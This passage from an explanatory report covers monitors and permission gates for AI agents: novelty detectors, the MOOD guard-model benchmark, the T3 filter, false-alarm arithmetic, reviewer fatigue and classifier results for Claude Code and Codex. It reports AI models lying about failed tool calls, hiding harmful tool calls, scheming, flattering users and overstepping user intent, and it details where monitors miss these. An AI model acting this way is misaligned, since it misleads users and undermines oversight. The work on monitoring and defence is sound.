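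Even on new classes, this perfect detector caught less than 93 per cent of the network's errors in the median scenario. The errors it missed were all on familiar images. It did worse on the altered images and on the images designed to fool the network. It also rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly.

The 93 per cent figure would probably be far lower in ordinary use, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images are in the test. Suppose a network gets 60 of 1,000 familiar images wrong, and the tester adds 1,000 images from new classes, which the network can't get right. A perfect novelty detector catches 1,000 of the 1,060 errors, or 94 per cent. If the tester adds only 20 such images, the detector catches 20 of 80 errors, or 25 per cent.

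Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors on how well they found unfamiliar images and how well they found errors, and the two rankings differed. A method called Outside-the-Box, which flags anything outside a box drawn around the familiar data, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding unfamiliar images. An operator who picks a detector by its published novelty results may therefore not get the one that catches the most errors.

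Fitting Outside-the-Box without the training images that the network had misclassified raised its average recall for errors from 75 to 77 per cent. Average precision stayed at 68 per cent after rounding, although a statistical test showed a slight decline. A support desk can easily do the same by leaving tasks that reviewers marked as failures out of the reference set, so that repeats of those failures don't look normal.

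### What the scores measure

Guérin and colleagues assumed a perfect novelty detector. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual methods cannot produce one. A distance score measures how far an input's features (the activations in a late layer of the network) are from those of past inputs. A confidence score measures how uncertain the model is about which label to assign. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source, and training a classifier does not require it to learn features that would reveal this.

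The simplest example is a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, because its training had never required it to tell the two apart. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance.

To find out how common this is, they built what they call an oracle:

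1. Run familiar and unfamiliar images through a trained network and record their features.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups, with the right answers supplied. A real detector never has this advantage.
3. Test the classifier on new images from both groups.

They treat the oracle's remaining error as irreducible for any distance score. That is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might do better. Still, the oracle made clear errors on difficult images with all four networks they tried, and more than 5 per cent of error remained with a much larger model trained on internet-scale data.

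Real detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select the most useful directions in the data, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by over 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so an operator can't choose them before knowing what kind of novelty will appear.

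Confidence scores were poor at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The networks gave low scores to familiar photographs that showed several objects, because more than one label was correct, and high scores to pictures of striped textures that no label fitted. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted over 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average.

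The study's one language test had an even worse result. It used BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same kind of threshold, the confidence scores accepted more than 95 per cent of examples from SNLI and more than 92 per cent from QNLI, two other datasets. However, SNLI poses the same problem with the same three answers, so BART may have been confident there because it was right, in which case an operator would not want those examples flagged.

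### Why the usual remedies fall short

A model of familiar data can flag improbable inputs, but it can't by itself determine the odds that an input x is unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule, those odds depend on p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x | familiar), and the model estimates only the denominator.

Li and colleagues use an example with a single number per input to illustrate how a better model of familiar data can be a worse detector. Familiar values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, unfamiliar values follow one with a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the familiar data, −2 and 2 are equally improbable, even though −2 almost certainly comes from the familiar group. Ranking inputs by improbability under this model gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model with a mean far below zero would rank the inputs from low to high, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

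The likelihood ratio described earlier is an attempt to supply the missing numerator, with the base model standing in for unfamiliar text.

The members of an ensemble disagree because several solutions fit the limited training data, so their disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulates. In an experiment with a simple statistical approximation to an ensemble, detection got worse as the training set grew. The support desk's log grows every day, so such a detector should become more confident about refunds but no better at recognising delivery changes.

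Developers can also add an "anything else" category and train the classifier on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It put bottles and cans in the extra category, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. If the company filled its extra category with spam, the classifier might catch more spam but still treat a delivery change as an address change.

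### How much carries over to agents

The exact figures from image classifiers are weak evidence about current language-model agents, but two of the arguments still apply because they don't depend on images. First, if a system fails on familiar tasks, a novelty detector will miss those failures. Second, no score can reflect a difference that is missing from the representation used to compute it.

Language models have much richer representations than a network that learned to distinguish three kinds of picture. Their training text covers dogs, couriers and customs forms, and the LLaMA tests described earlier separated text from different domains almost perfectly. But training a model for a narrow job can discard some of that richness, which matters for guard models because they learn only to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones.

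Novelty is in one respect a poorer guide to error for agents than for classifiers. A classifier trained to recognise only cats and trucks will always mislabel a dog, so any input correctly flagged as a new class is also an error. An agent, however, may handle its first Hungarian refund perfectly. Wu and colleagues' agent even tended to do better on familiar samples that were far from the centre of its training data.

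### The strongest case for adding a detector

Novelty scores may be more useful for detecting unsafe behaviour, because guard models can only learn from the misbehaviour that their developers thought to include in the training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* tests this with Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), a benchmark from May 2026.

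Such a test is hard to run on a commercial guard model, because its training data may already include any misbehaviour a tester might choose. The MOOD team therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of misbehaviour. They added two novelty scores: perplexity under a model fine-tuned on safe conversations, and Mahalanobis distance from safe conversations in the guard model's activations.

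The combined score is S = S_guard + λS_novelty. The weight λ is the largest that doesn't reduce recall on the familiar kind of unsafe conversation, so the team needed no examples of the seven held-out kinds to set it. Every monitor then used a threshold at which it flagged 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations, or about 22 of 2,160. With Gemma 2 9B, the share of unsafe conversations that each monitor flagged was:

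| Kind of misbehaviour | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that trick the model into a harmful answer) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing tools or failed tool calls | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Harmful tool calls hidden from the user | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
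| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming (planning harm while avoiding detection) | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Subtly steering the user into harm | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Average recall rises from 38.8 to 45.7 per cent. That average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, on which the guard model was already good. On the seven held-out kinds alone, recall rises from 31.3 to 39.2 per cent. Jailbreaks account for the largest share of the gain, followed by scheming.

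Detection was worst in the rows on tools and code, which are the most relevant to an agent. The monitor with both scores caught about 55 of the 4,944 conversations in those three groups, or 1.1 per cent, which is hardly more than the 1 per cent of safe conversations it flagged by mistake.

In one example, a user asks for a gym playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. The support agent does the same in the bottom right cell of the opening table. A fixed rule could hold back any reply that follows an unresolved tool error, but MOOD didn't compare its monitors with such rules.

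The results suggest that detection is poor here because a lie about a tool call takes up only a few tokens, and perplexity averages over all of them. Mahalanobis distance does better on these groups. Plots of the activations in Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter guard model, show that these groups lie away from the line between safe and unsafe training examples. But the improvement is large only in relative terms. With that model, adding Mahalanobis distance raised recall on insecure code from zero to 3.2 per cent.

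### Other ways to raise recall

Lowering the guard model's threshold is one simpler alternative to adding novelty scores. If the guard model alone may flag 2 per cent of familiar safe conversations instead of 1 per cent, its average recall rises from 38.8 to 44.1 per cent, nearly as high as with both novelty scores at 1 per cent. Adding the novelty scores at the 2 per cent limit raises average recall further, to 50.2 per cent. At a 0.5 per cent limit, they raise it only from 33.7 to 35.5 per cent.

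In the Qwen2.5 family, a guard model of 1.5 billion parameters combined with both novelty scores had an average recall of 36.7 per cent, slightly above the 36.0 per cent of a guard model of 32 billion parameters on its own. This result is the basis for the claim that adding a detector helps more than making the model 20 times larger. The small model with novelty scores caught more jailbreaks and scheming, while the large model was better on familiar unsafe conversations and subtle steering.

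The claim does not hold for Gemma 2. The 2-billion-parameter model with both scores reached 34.8 per cent, below the 40.4 per cent of the 27-billion-parameter guard model alone. The larger model might also have scored higher with different training settings, since the MOOD team suspect that theirs didn't suit it.

Five Gemma 2 9B guard models, combined by taking the highest of their scores, averaged 37.1 per cent, slightly less than a single one. Their outputs were highly correlated, so combining them added little information.

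Training on more kinds of misbehaviour raised recall much more than adding novelty scores did. For each of the seven kinds, the team trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six. Average recall on the kind left out was 51.8 per cent with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 31.3 per cent for the original guard model and 39.2 per cent for the version with both novelty scores. Some of this gain comes from similarities between the kinds, especially the two that involve deception about tools. The gain was also very uneven, with recall reaching 81.6 per cent on scheming but only 1.9 per cent on insecure code.

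An operator with labelled examples of several kinds of misbehaviour should therefore train a guard model on them before adding a novelty score. The two can work together, but the experiments don't show how much a novelty score adds to a guard model with broader training.

### The cost in harmless novelty

The 1 per cent false-positive rate applies only to familiar conversations. To see what happens with harmless but unfamiliar ones, the MOOD team had 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili and kept every threshold the same:

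| Monitor, Gemma 2 9B | Average recall | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With a model's own estimate of its uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both perplexity and Mahalanobis | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall by six points but made the monitor flag nearly every safe conversation in Swahili. This is a clear case of the Hungarian refund problem, because the conversations' meaning had not changed. Perplexity gave most of the same gain in recall with far fewer of these false alarms.

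After the team added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis score, the share of the Swahili test set that the monitor flagged fell to 7.6 per cent, and average recall did not change.

The formula for Mahalanobis distance may explain why so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose 10,000 English conversations have a standard deviation of 0.1 on some feature, and all Swahili ones lie 10 units, or 100 standard deviations, from the mean. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data barely moves the mean, but it raises the standard deviation, which the detector uses as its measure of normal variation, to about 0.46. Other Swahili conversations are then only 22 standard deviations away.

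The same change may also make the monitor less likely to flag harmful Swahili conversations. MOOD has no test set of these, so the unchanged recall on the original test sets doesn't show that the monitor would still catch misbehaviour in Swahili. After the change, the monitor still flagged safe Swahili conversations more than seven times as often as familiar ones.

The support company could do the equivalent by adding 20 checked Hungarian refunds to the reference set. That would probably stop most of the flags, but 20 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. The detector would stop escalating Hungarian refunds long before the company had good evidence that the agent handles them well. The cohort rule would keep escalating them until the agent had completed 299 clean runs.

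### Flagging whatever is untypical

The MOOD monitors use novelty to supplement a guard model. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, go further and propose a safety filter that learns only from safe prompts. Their method, T3, works as follows:

1. Collect about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections of instructions and questions.
2. Turn each prompt into embeddings with three different models.
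3. For each model, compute four measures of how a new prompt's neighbourhood overlaps with those of the safe prompts. One measure, for example, is whether the new prompt lies as close to some safe prompt as that prompt's own nearest neighbours do.
4. Fit a statistical model to the resulting 12 numbers for safe prompts, and flag a new prompt if its numbers are unusual.

Two of the four measures also depend on the other prompts in the test batch, so the same prompt could score differently on live traffic than in a benchmark.

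The results below are for the version that uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe examples. They give the share of safe prompts that each system flags when its threshold catches 95 per cent of harmful ones, so lower is better:

| Harmful prompts from | T3 | Best other system tested |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive language) | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5% | 10.7% |
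| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench (jailbreaks) | 45.4% | 67% |
| XSTest (attack prompts) | 87.6% | 73.8% |

These results are impressive for a filter trained without harmful examples, particularly on offensive language and direct requests for harm. T3 also did well on harmful requests disguised as study questions, where it had an AUROC of 0.98 and flagged 4.4 per cent of safe prompts.

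The harmful and safe prompts came from different collections, however, so T3 could separate them partly by style or subject. Angry social media posts differ from requests for help in many ways besides harmfulness. The same problem applies to the AUROC of 0.998 on prompts that violate human resources policies, because a filter that flagged every prompt about human resources might score almost as well.

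T3 learned from safe text that Ganguly and colleagues describe as English, and its AUROC for toxic prompts in 14 languages was between 0.977 and 0.982. It detected toxic prompts no better in English than in the other languages, which suggests that it wasn't relying on language alone. But the safe prompts in this comparison were held out from the same collection T3 learned from, so the result doesn't show how many harmless Hungarian prompts it would flag. MOOD's Swahili test is a reason to measure that separately.

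T3 performed poorly when harmful and harmless text were similar. On HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two answers, neither T3 nor any other method did much better than chance. The two answers often differed by little more than a phrase, and even the preferred ones contained toxic language. On XSTest, T3's AUROC was 0.58, or 0.68 with a different statistical model, while the guard model DuoGuard reached 0.84.

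Ganguly and colleagues conclude that typicality works when safe and harmful inputs occupy separate regions, and they suggest combining it with methods that reason about intent. At the support desk, T3 might catch a customer who pastes in a jailbreak. It would probably miss a fraudster who politely asks to change the address on somebody else's account, because the wording is ordinary.

### What a novelty flag can tell an operator

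Of the three questions in the first section, a novelty score is most useful for the first, whether a task is new, but it can miss a new task if the model has not learned to represent the features that distinguish it. The score helps predict failure only if the agent does worse on unfamiliar tasks, which each company has to check against its own outcomes. It can improve a guard model's recall on some unforeseen kinds of unsafe behaviour, but the MOOD results give little reason to rely on it for detecting deception about tools.

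A flag is best understood as a warning that the agent's track record may not apply to the task. This is a good reason to have someone check the task, but not to refuse it or assume that the agent has made a mistake. If reviewers record the outcome of each flagged task, the company can compare the failure rate with that of a random sample of unflagged tasks. If flagged tasks fail no more often than unflagged ones, the detector may still be measuring novelty accurately, but it doesn't help the company find failures.

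## False alarms and misses at production volume

A gate that does well on a test set can still raise mostly false alarms in service, because bad tasks are usually much rarer in a live queue than in a test. The share of flags that are real depends on the base rate π, which is the share of all tasks that the agent would get wrong, as well as on recall, r, and the false-positive rate, f. Here the gate should flag these bad tasks and pass all the others. Out of N tasks, the gate rightly flags Nπr and wrongly flags N(1 − π)f, so

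share of flags that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose the support company's agent would get 20 of its 1,000 daily tasks wrong, and the gate has a recall of 45 per cent. At an FPR of 1 per cent, the gate catches 9 of the 20 and raises 9.8 false alarms on the other 980, so 48 per cent of its flags are real. These inputs are illustrative, and the result changes a great deal with the FPR and the base rate:

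| Bad tasks a day | FPR | Caught a day | False alarms a day | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 9 | 9.8 | 48% |
| 20 | 5% | 9 | 49 | 16% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.45 | 10 | 4% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 | 50 | 0.9% |

If the company improves its agent so that it fails once a day instead of 20 times, 96 per cent of the flags at a 1 per cent false positive rate are false, even though the gate works as before.

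Higher recall does little to change this. The odds that a flag is real are π/(1 − π) × r/f, so doubling recall doubles the odds, while cutting the FPR to a tenth multiplies them by ten. With one bad task a day and an FPR of 1 per cent, even perfect recall would raise the share of real flags only from 4 to 9 per cent. At the original recall, cutting the FPR to 0.1 per cent would raise the share to 31 per cent. For half the flags to be real at that recall, the FPR would have to be about 0.045 per cent, and the split-conformal method needs more than 2,200 set-aside tasks to support a rate that low.

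### The precedent in intrusion detection

Computer security faced the same problem decades ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer installation that logs a million audit records a day and has two attempted intrusions a day. Each attempt affects ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusive record and had an FPR of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. At the same FPR but with a recall of 70 per cent, 58 per cent would be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, about 2 per cent would be real even with perfect recall.

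Axelsson doubted that any detector could combine an FPR of 1 in 100,000 with a recall of even 50 to 70 per cent. He also believed that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore them all, even if there were few enough to investigate. He had no measurements of this, and he acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption.

His example also shows why an operator has to state which unit its FPR is based on. If the installation groups its records into events of ten records each, it has 100,000 events a day, and an FPR of 1 in 100,000 gives one false alarm a day instead of ten. An agent's FPR per action also differs from its FPR per task, because false alarms accumulate over the steps of a run.

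Some intrusion detection systems are novelty detectors that learn a profile of harmless network traffic and flag departures from it. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson observed that organisations rarely used machine learning for intrusion detection in real operations, compared with other approaches, despite extensive academic research. This history is a reason to ask for results from live traffic when assessing novelty detectors for agents, though it doesn't prove that they will fare the same.

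### What reviewers can absorb

At five minutes per review, the 19 daily flags in the first row of the table take about an hour and a half, and the 58 in the second row take nearly five hours. One reviewer can handle 96 flags in an eight-hour day, so both workloads seem manageable. But flags arrive unevenly, and delays grow quickly as the workload approaches that limit.

A standard queueing formula gives the average time from flag to decision as 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of flags the reviewer can handle per hour (12 in this case) and λ is the number that arrive per hour. It assumes that flags arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. With 20 bad tasks a day and the same recall as before:

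| FPR | Flags a day | Average time from flag to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 6 minutes |
| 5% | 58 | 13 minutes |
| 8% | 87 | 56 minutes |
| 9% | 97 | Grows without limit |

A gate that runs comfortably at 5 per cent can therefore become unusable if Christmas traffic raises its FPR to 9 per cent.

The company also has to decide what happens to a flagged task that nobody has reviewed yet. If the task runs automatically after an hour, the gate stops protecting customers when the queue is longest. If it waits, customers with harmless but unusual requests wait longest, and some will write again and add to the queue.

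### Approval by habit

Reviewers can keep up with a long queue by reading less of each task. Some evidence of this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which originally asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

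These approval rates don't prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and someone who read every prompt might also approve 97 per cent of them. A better test is whether people notice dangerous commands.

Anthropic commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it never ran anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A classifier that Anthropic had built to replace the prompts blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

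Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product, and testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than developers working on their own code. The 13.6 per cent figure may therefore underestimate how often developers catch dangerous commands in real work. The drop during a session is harder to dismiss, because one would expect it from people who have approved dozens of harmless prompts.

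When a gate escalates tasks to human reviewers, the number of failures stopped also depends on how many the reviewers recognise. If the support company's gate flags 9 of the 20 bad tasks and reviewers recognise 90 per cent of those, they stop about eight failures a day. If reviewers recognise only 13.6 per cent, they stop about one, and the combined recall of the gate and reviewers is 6 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the gate alone.

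Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the gate off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node script, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of people using its coding agent, Codex, allowed every command beginning with "python".

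The support company could test its reviewers by occasionally placing known bad tasks in the queue, with their actions disabled, and recording how often the reviewers reject them. If the rejection rate falls as daily flags increase, a threshold that flags fewer tasks may stop more failures overall, even though the gate catches fewer of them.

### What companies report from live gates

The companies that make coding agents have replaced many of these prompts with permission classifiers, which check whether an action is dangerous or exceeds what the user authorised, not whether it is novel. They are still useful evidence about deployed gates, because they operate under the same base rates and limits on human attention.

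Claude Code's auto mode first lets through actions that fixed rules consider safe, such as reading files or editing them within the project. A classifier judges the rest in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic measured both on its employees' real tool calls and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

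| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage can only remove flags, so it lowers the false-positive rate and raises the miss rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

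Even with a very low FPR of 0.4 per cent, most blocks can be false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. If one in 1,000 reviewed actions were dangerous, an invented figure, only about 17 per cent of blocks would be correct. Auto mode limits the disruption from false alarms by returning the reason for the block to the agent, which can then try a safer approach. A person becomes involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt by the agent and takes no human time.

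Trębacz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for Codex. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can affect. A second agent reviews the other 720 and denies seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, and the user decides the other three.

On real traffic inside OpenAI, the reviewing agent approved 99.1 per cent of the actions submitted to it. Users had approved these actions, so the other 0.9 per cent are false alarms only if the users judged correctly. The agent caught 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, which Trębacz and colleagues used because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous cases.

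Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has published less about errors. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 per cent of chats are interrupted at least once. They give neither a false-alarm rate nor a miss rate. The block rate can't replace these, because the blocked actions could all be dangerous or all be harmless.

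They also ran the same cases repeatedly to find ones that the classifier sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked. This inconsistency usually meant that the classifier's instructions were unclear. A gate with this problem may block an action and then allow it when the agent tries again, so an operator should count repeated attempts together.

Published production figures are therefore scarce. Of these three companies, only Anthropic reports a false-positive rate on harmless live actions and a miss rate on real cases, and the miss rate is based on 52 examples. None of the three companies' classifiers scores novelty. GEM, the MOOD monitors and T3 do, but their published tests used prepared datasets instead of a live queue. An operator that wants a production error rate for a novelty detector has to measure it.

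### Why misses are hard to count

Reviewers see every false alarm because the gate sends it to them, but a miss goes through like any other task. If the company checks only flagged tasks, it knows only about the failures the gate caught, so recall appears to be 100 per cent, an error statisticians call verification bias.

Customer complaints reveal some misses, but too few to correct the recall estimate. Over ten days, the gate with 45 per cent recall catches 90 bad tasks and misses 110. If customers report one in five of the misses, the company learns of 22 and calculates a recall of 90/112, or 80 per cent. Checking only flagged tasks also inflates the estimate of the agent's failure rate. At an FPR of 1 per cent, 48 per cent of the checked tasks are failures, compared with 2 per cent of all tasks.

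Anthropic's 52 real cases have the same weakness. They came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set cannot include overeager actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions as people, its true miss rate is higher than the measured 17 per cent. With only 52 cases, sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 9 to 30 per cent.

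Other tests of auto mode gave very different miss rates:

| Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| The commands shown to the 1,053 paid testers | 11% |
| Anthropic's 52 real cases | 17% |
| AmPermBench, an outside stress test | Up to 81% |

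Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, so the rows don't all describe the same version. The tests also used different tasks. According to *SteerBench-Work* (2026), AmPermBench used 128 prompts that led to 253 state-changing actions, and its designers deliberately left the user's authorisation unclear. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), the source of the 81 per cent figure, reports that the classifier never reviewed 36.8 per cent of the actions. These probably include edits to project files, which auto mode allows by rule, but a gate's miss rate has to include whatever its exemptions let through.

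Verification bias can also affect comparisons between two gates. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The comparison leaves out sessions the pipeline didn't flag, so it doesn't show how often either mode leads to harm overall. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work.

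### Auditing tasks that pass

The remedy is to check a random sample of the tasks the gate lets through. The sample has to be random, because reviewers who choose tasks that look odd will again find mainly the failures that are easy to notice.

Random audits are slow to find rare failures. Suppose the company audits 2 per cent of its 1,000 daily tasks, or 20 a day, and 0.5 per cent of passed tasks go wrong. In ten days, it would do 200 reviews, which take about 17 hours. It would find one failure on average, with a 37 per cent chance of finding none. By the formula for clean track records, finding none would still be compatible with a miss rate of about 1.5 per cent.

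The audit can also help estimate recall. If the company audits one passed task in 50, each failure it finds represents about 50 misses. In the example with 20 bad tasks a day, the gate catches 900 over 100 days, and the audit finds about 22 others. That suggests 1,100 misses and a recall of 900/2,000, or 45 per cent. But the audit could easily have found 13 or 31 by chance, so recall could be anywhere from about 37 to 58 per cent, even after 2,000 audits.

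The company can get more from the same number of reviews by auditing some tasks more often than others. It might check one in ten courier bookings and one in 100 ordinary refunds, so that each failed booking it finds represents ten misses and each failed refund represents 100. The estimate requires every passed task to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the company stops auditing refunds altogether, it cannot tell if the agent starts getting them wrong.

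Audits also take reviewers' time away from flags. Twenty audits take 100 minutes a day, slightly more than the reviewer spends on all the flags at a 1 per cent FPR. Because the audited tasks have already run, audits can wait until the queue is short, but they can't prevent the failures they find. Mixing audited tasks with flagged ones, unlabelled, also helps keep reviewers from approving the audited ones simply because they passed the gate.

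### Late outcomes and drift

Even a careful reviewer can't recognise some failures on the day. If the agent tells a customer that a parcel will arrive next week, nobody knows until then whether the booking worked. Suppose half of failures are discovered within a week and nearly all the rest within a month. Last week's failure rate will then appear to be about half the true rate, so the agent will seem to have just improved even when it hasn't. A fair comparison counts only the failures discovered within, say, seven days of each task. This underestimates the total but treats every week alike.

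The traffic and the agent keep changing. Novelty scores are available immediately, so a company can monitor them for drift (a gradual or sudden change in the tasks it receives) without waiting for outcomes. A common tool is the control chart, which plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it leaves its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends designing the chart to detect important changes as quickly as possible while keeping false alarms below a set rate.

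The simplest chart raises an alarm when one day's average score is more than three standard deviations (3σ) from its usual value. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up smaller deviations. For upward shifts, its value on day i is

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − μ_0 − k)

where x_i is the day's average score, μ_0 is the usual average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when S_i exceeds a limit h, and a similar sum tracks downward shifts. Common settings are k = σ/2 and h = 4σ. If the daily average rises permanently by one standard deviation, the CUSUM takes about 8 days on average to detect it, compared with 44 days for the 3σ chart. It also raises more false alarms, about one every 168 days instead of one every 370. These averages assume that daily scores are independent and normally distributed.

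Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, combined such charts with novelty scores for medical images. They measured how similar each image's features were to the average of the familiar images and flagged any image more than three standard deviations from the usual similarity. The published version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, reports sensitivity, which is recall for unfamiliar images, and specificity, which is one minus the FPR on familiar ones. The last column below applies the base-rate formula to a day with four unfamiliar images among 100:

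| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged images that are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices in one orientation | CT slices in other orientations | 0.980 | 0.848 | 21% |
| Chest X-rays | Other kinds of medical image | 0.984 | 0.991 | 82% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Paediatric chest X-rays | 0.854 | 0.851 | 19% |

The CT and chest X-ray detectors have almost the same sensitivity, but about four in five flags would be false with one and fewer than one in five with the other. The CT detector also had an advantage that operators often lack, because its features came from a network trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar orientations. With features from a network trained without labels, sensitivity fell to 0.014. The CT figures in the published version are not entirely consistent, since one table gives 0.985 and 0.884. The preprint reported a higher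 sensitivity for paediatric X-rays, at 0.894.

The drift results come from simulations in which Zamzmi and colleagues drew 100 images a day for 60 days from public datasets. In the first month, up to 1 per cent of each day's images were unfamiliar. In the second, the share rose to 3–5 per cent for CT slices and paediatric X-rays, and to 2–4 per cent for other kinds of image. In the published version, the CUSUM detected the increase in CT slices after two days, in paediatric X-rays within a day and in other kinds of image at once. It also raised false alarms before the paediatric X-rays arrived. The 3σ chart did worse because averaging each day's scores hid the few unusual images.

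A drift alarm doesn't identify the cause. At the support desk, the average novelty score could rise because of a new product, a wave of fraud or a change in the website's contact form. The score could also stay the same while the agent gets worse, as it would after the unannounced change to the refund window.

Detecting that kind of change requires a chart of outcomes. van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, used one for a model that outlines structures on radiotherapy scans. Their system logs the model's outlines alongside the clinical ones, and in six months it detected 93 outliers, 16 shifts in trend and one gradual drift. These counts don't give a false-alarm or miss rate, but the method avoids verification bias when a clinical outline exists regardless of whether anyone suspected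 a problem. The support company has no second opinion on most of its refunds, so its outcome chart would have to rely on the random audits. At 20 audits a day, even if the miss rate doubled from 0.5 to 1 per cent, the company would find two failures in ten days instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance.

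## Starting with cohort rules and testing what a detector adds

A company that can't build and staff two gates at once has to choose which to build first. A common recommendation is to begin with cohort rules and add a novelty detector only if it catches failures that the rules miss. The argument has four premises:

1. A new deployment has too little data to calibrate a detector.
2. Much of what is new to an agent shows in recorded attributes, such as the tool or the language.
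3. People can read a rule, contest it and correct it.
4. Running the rules produces the checked outcomes that the operator needs to judge any detector.

### Where the advice comes from

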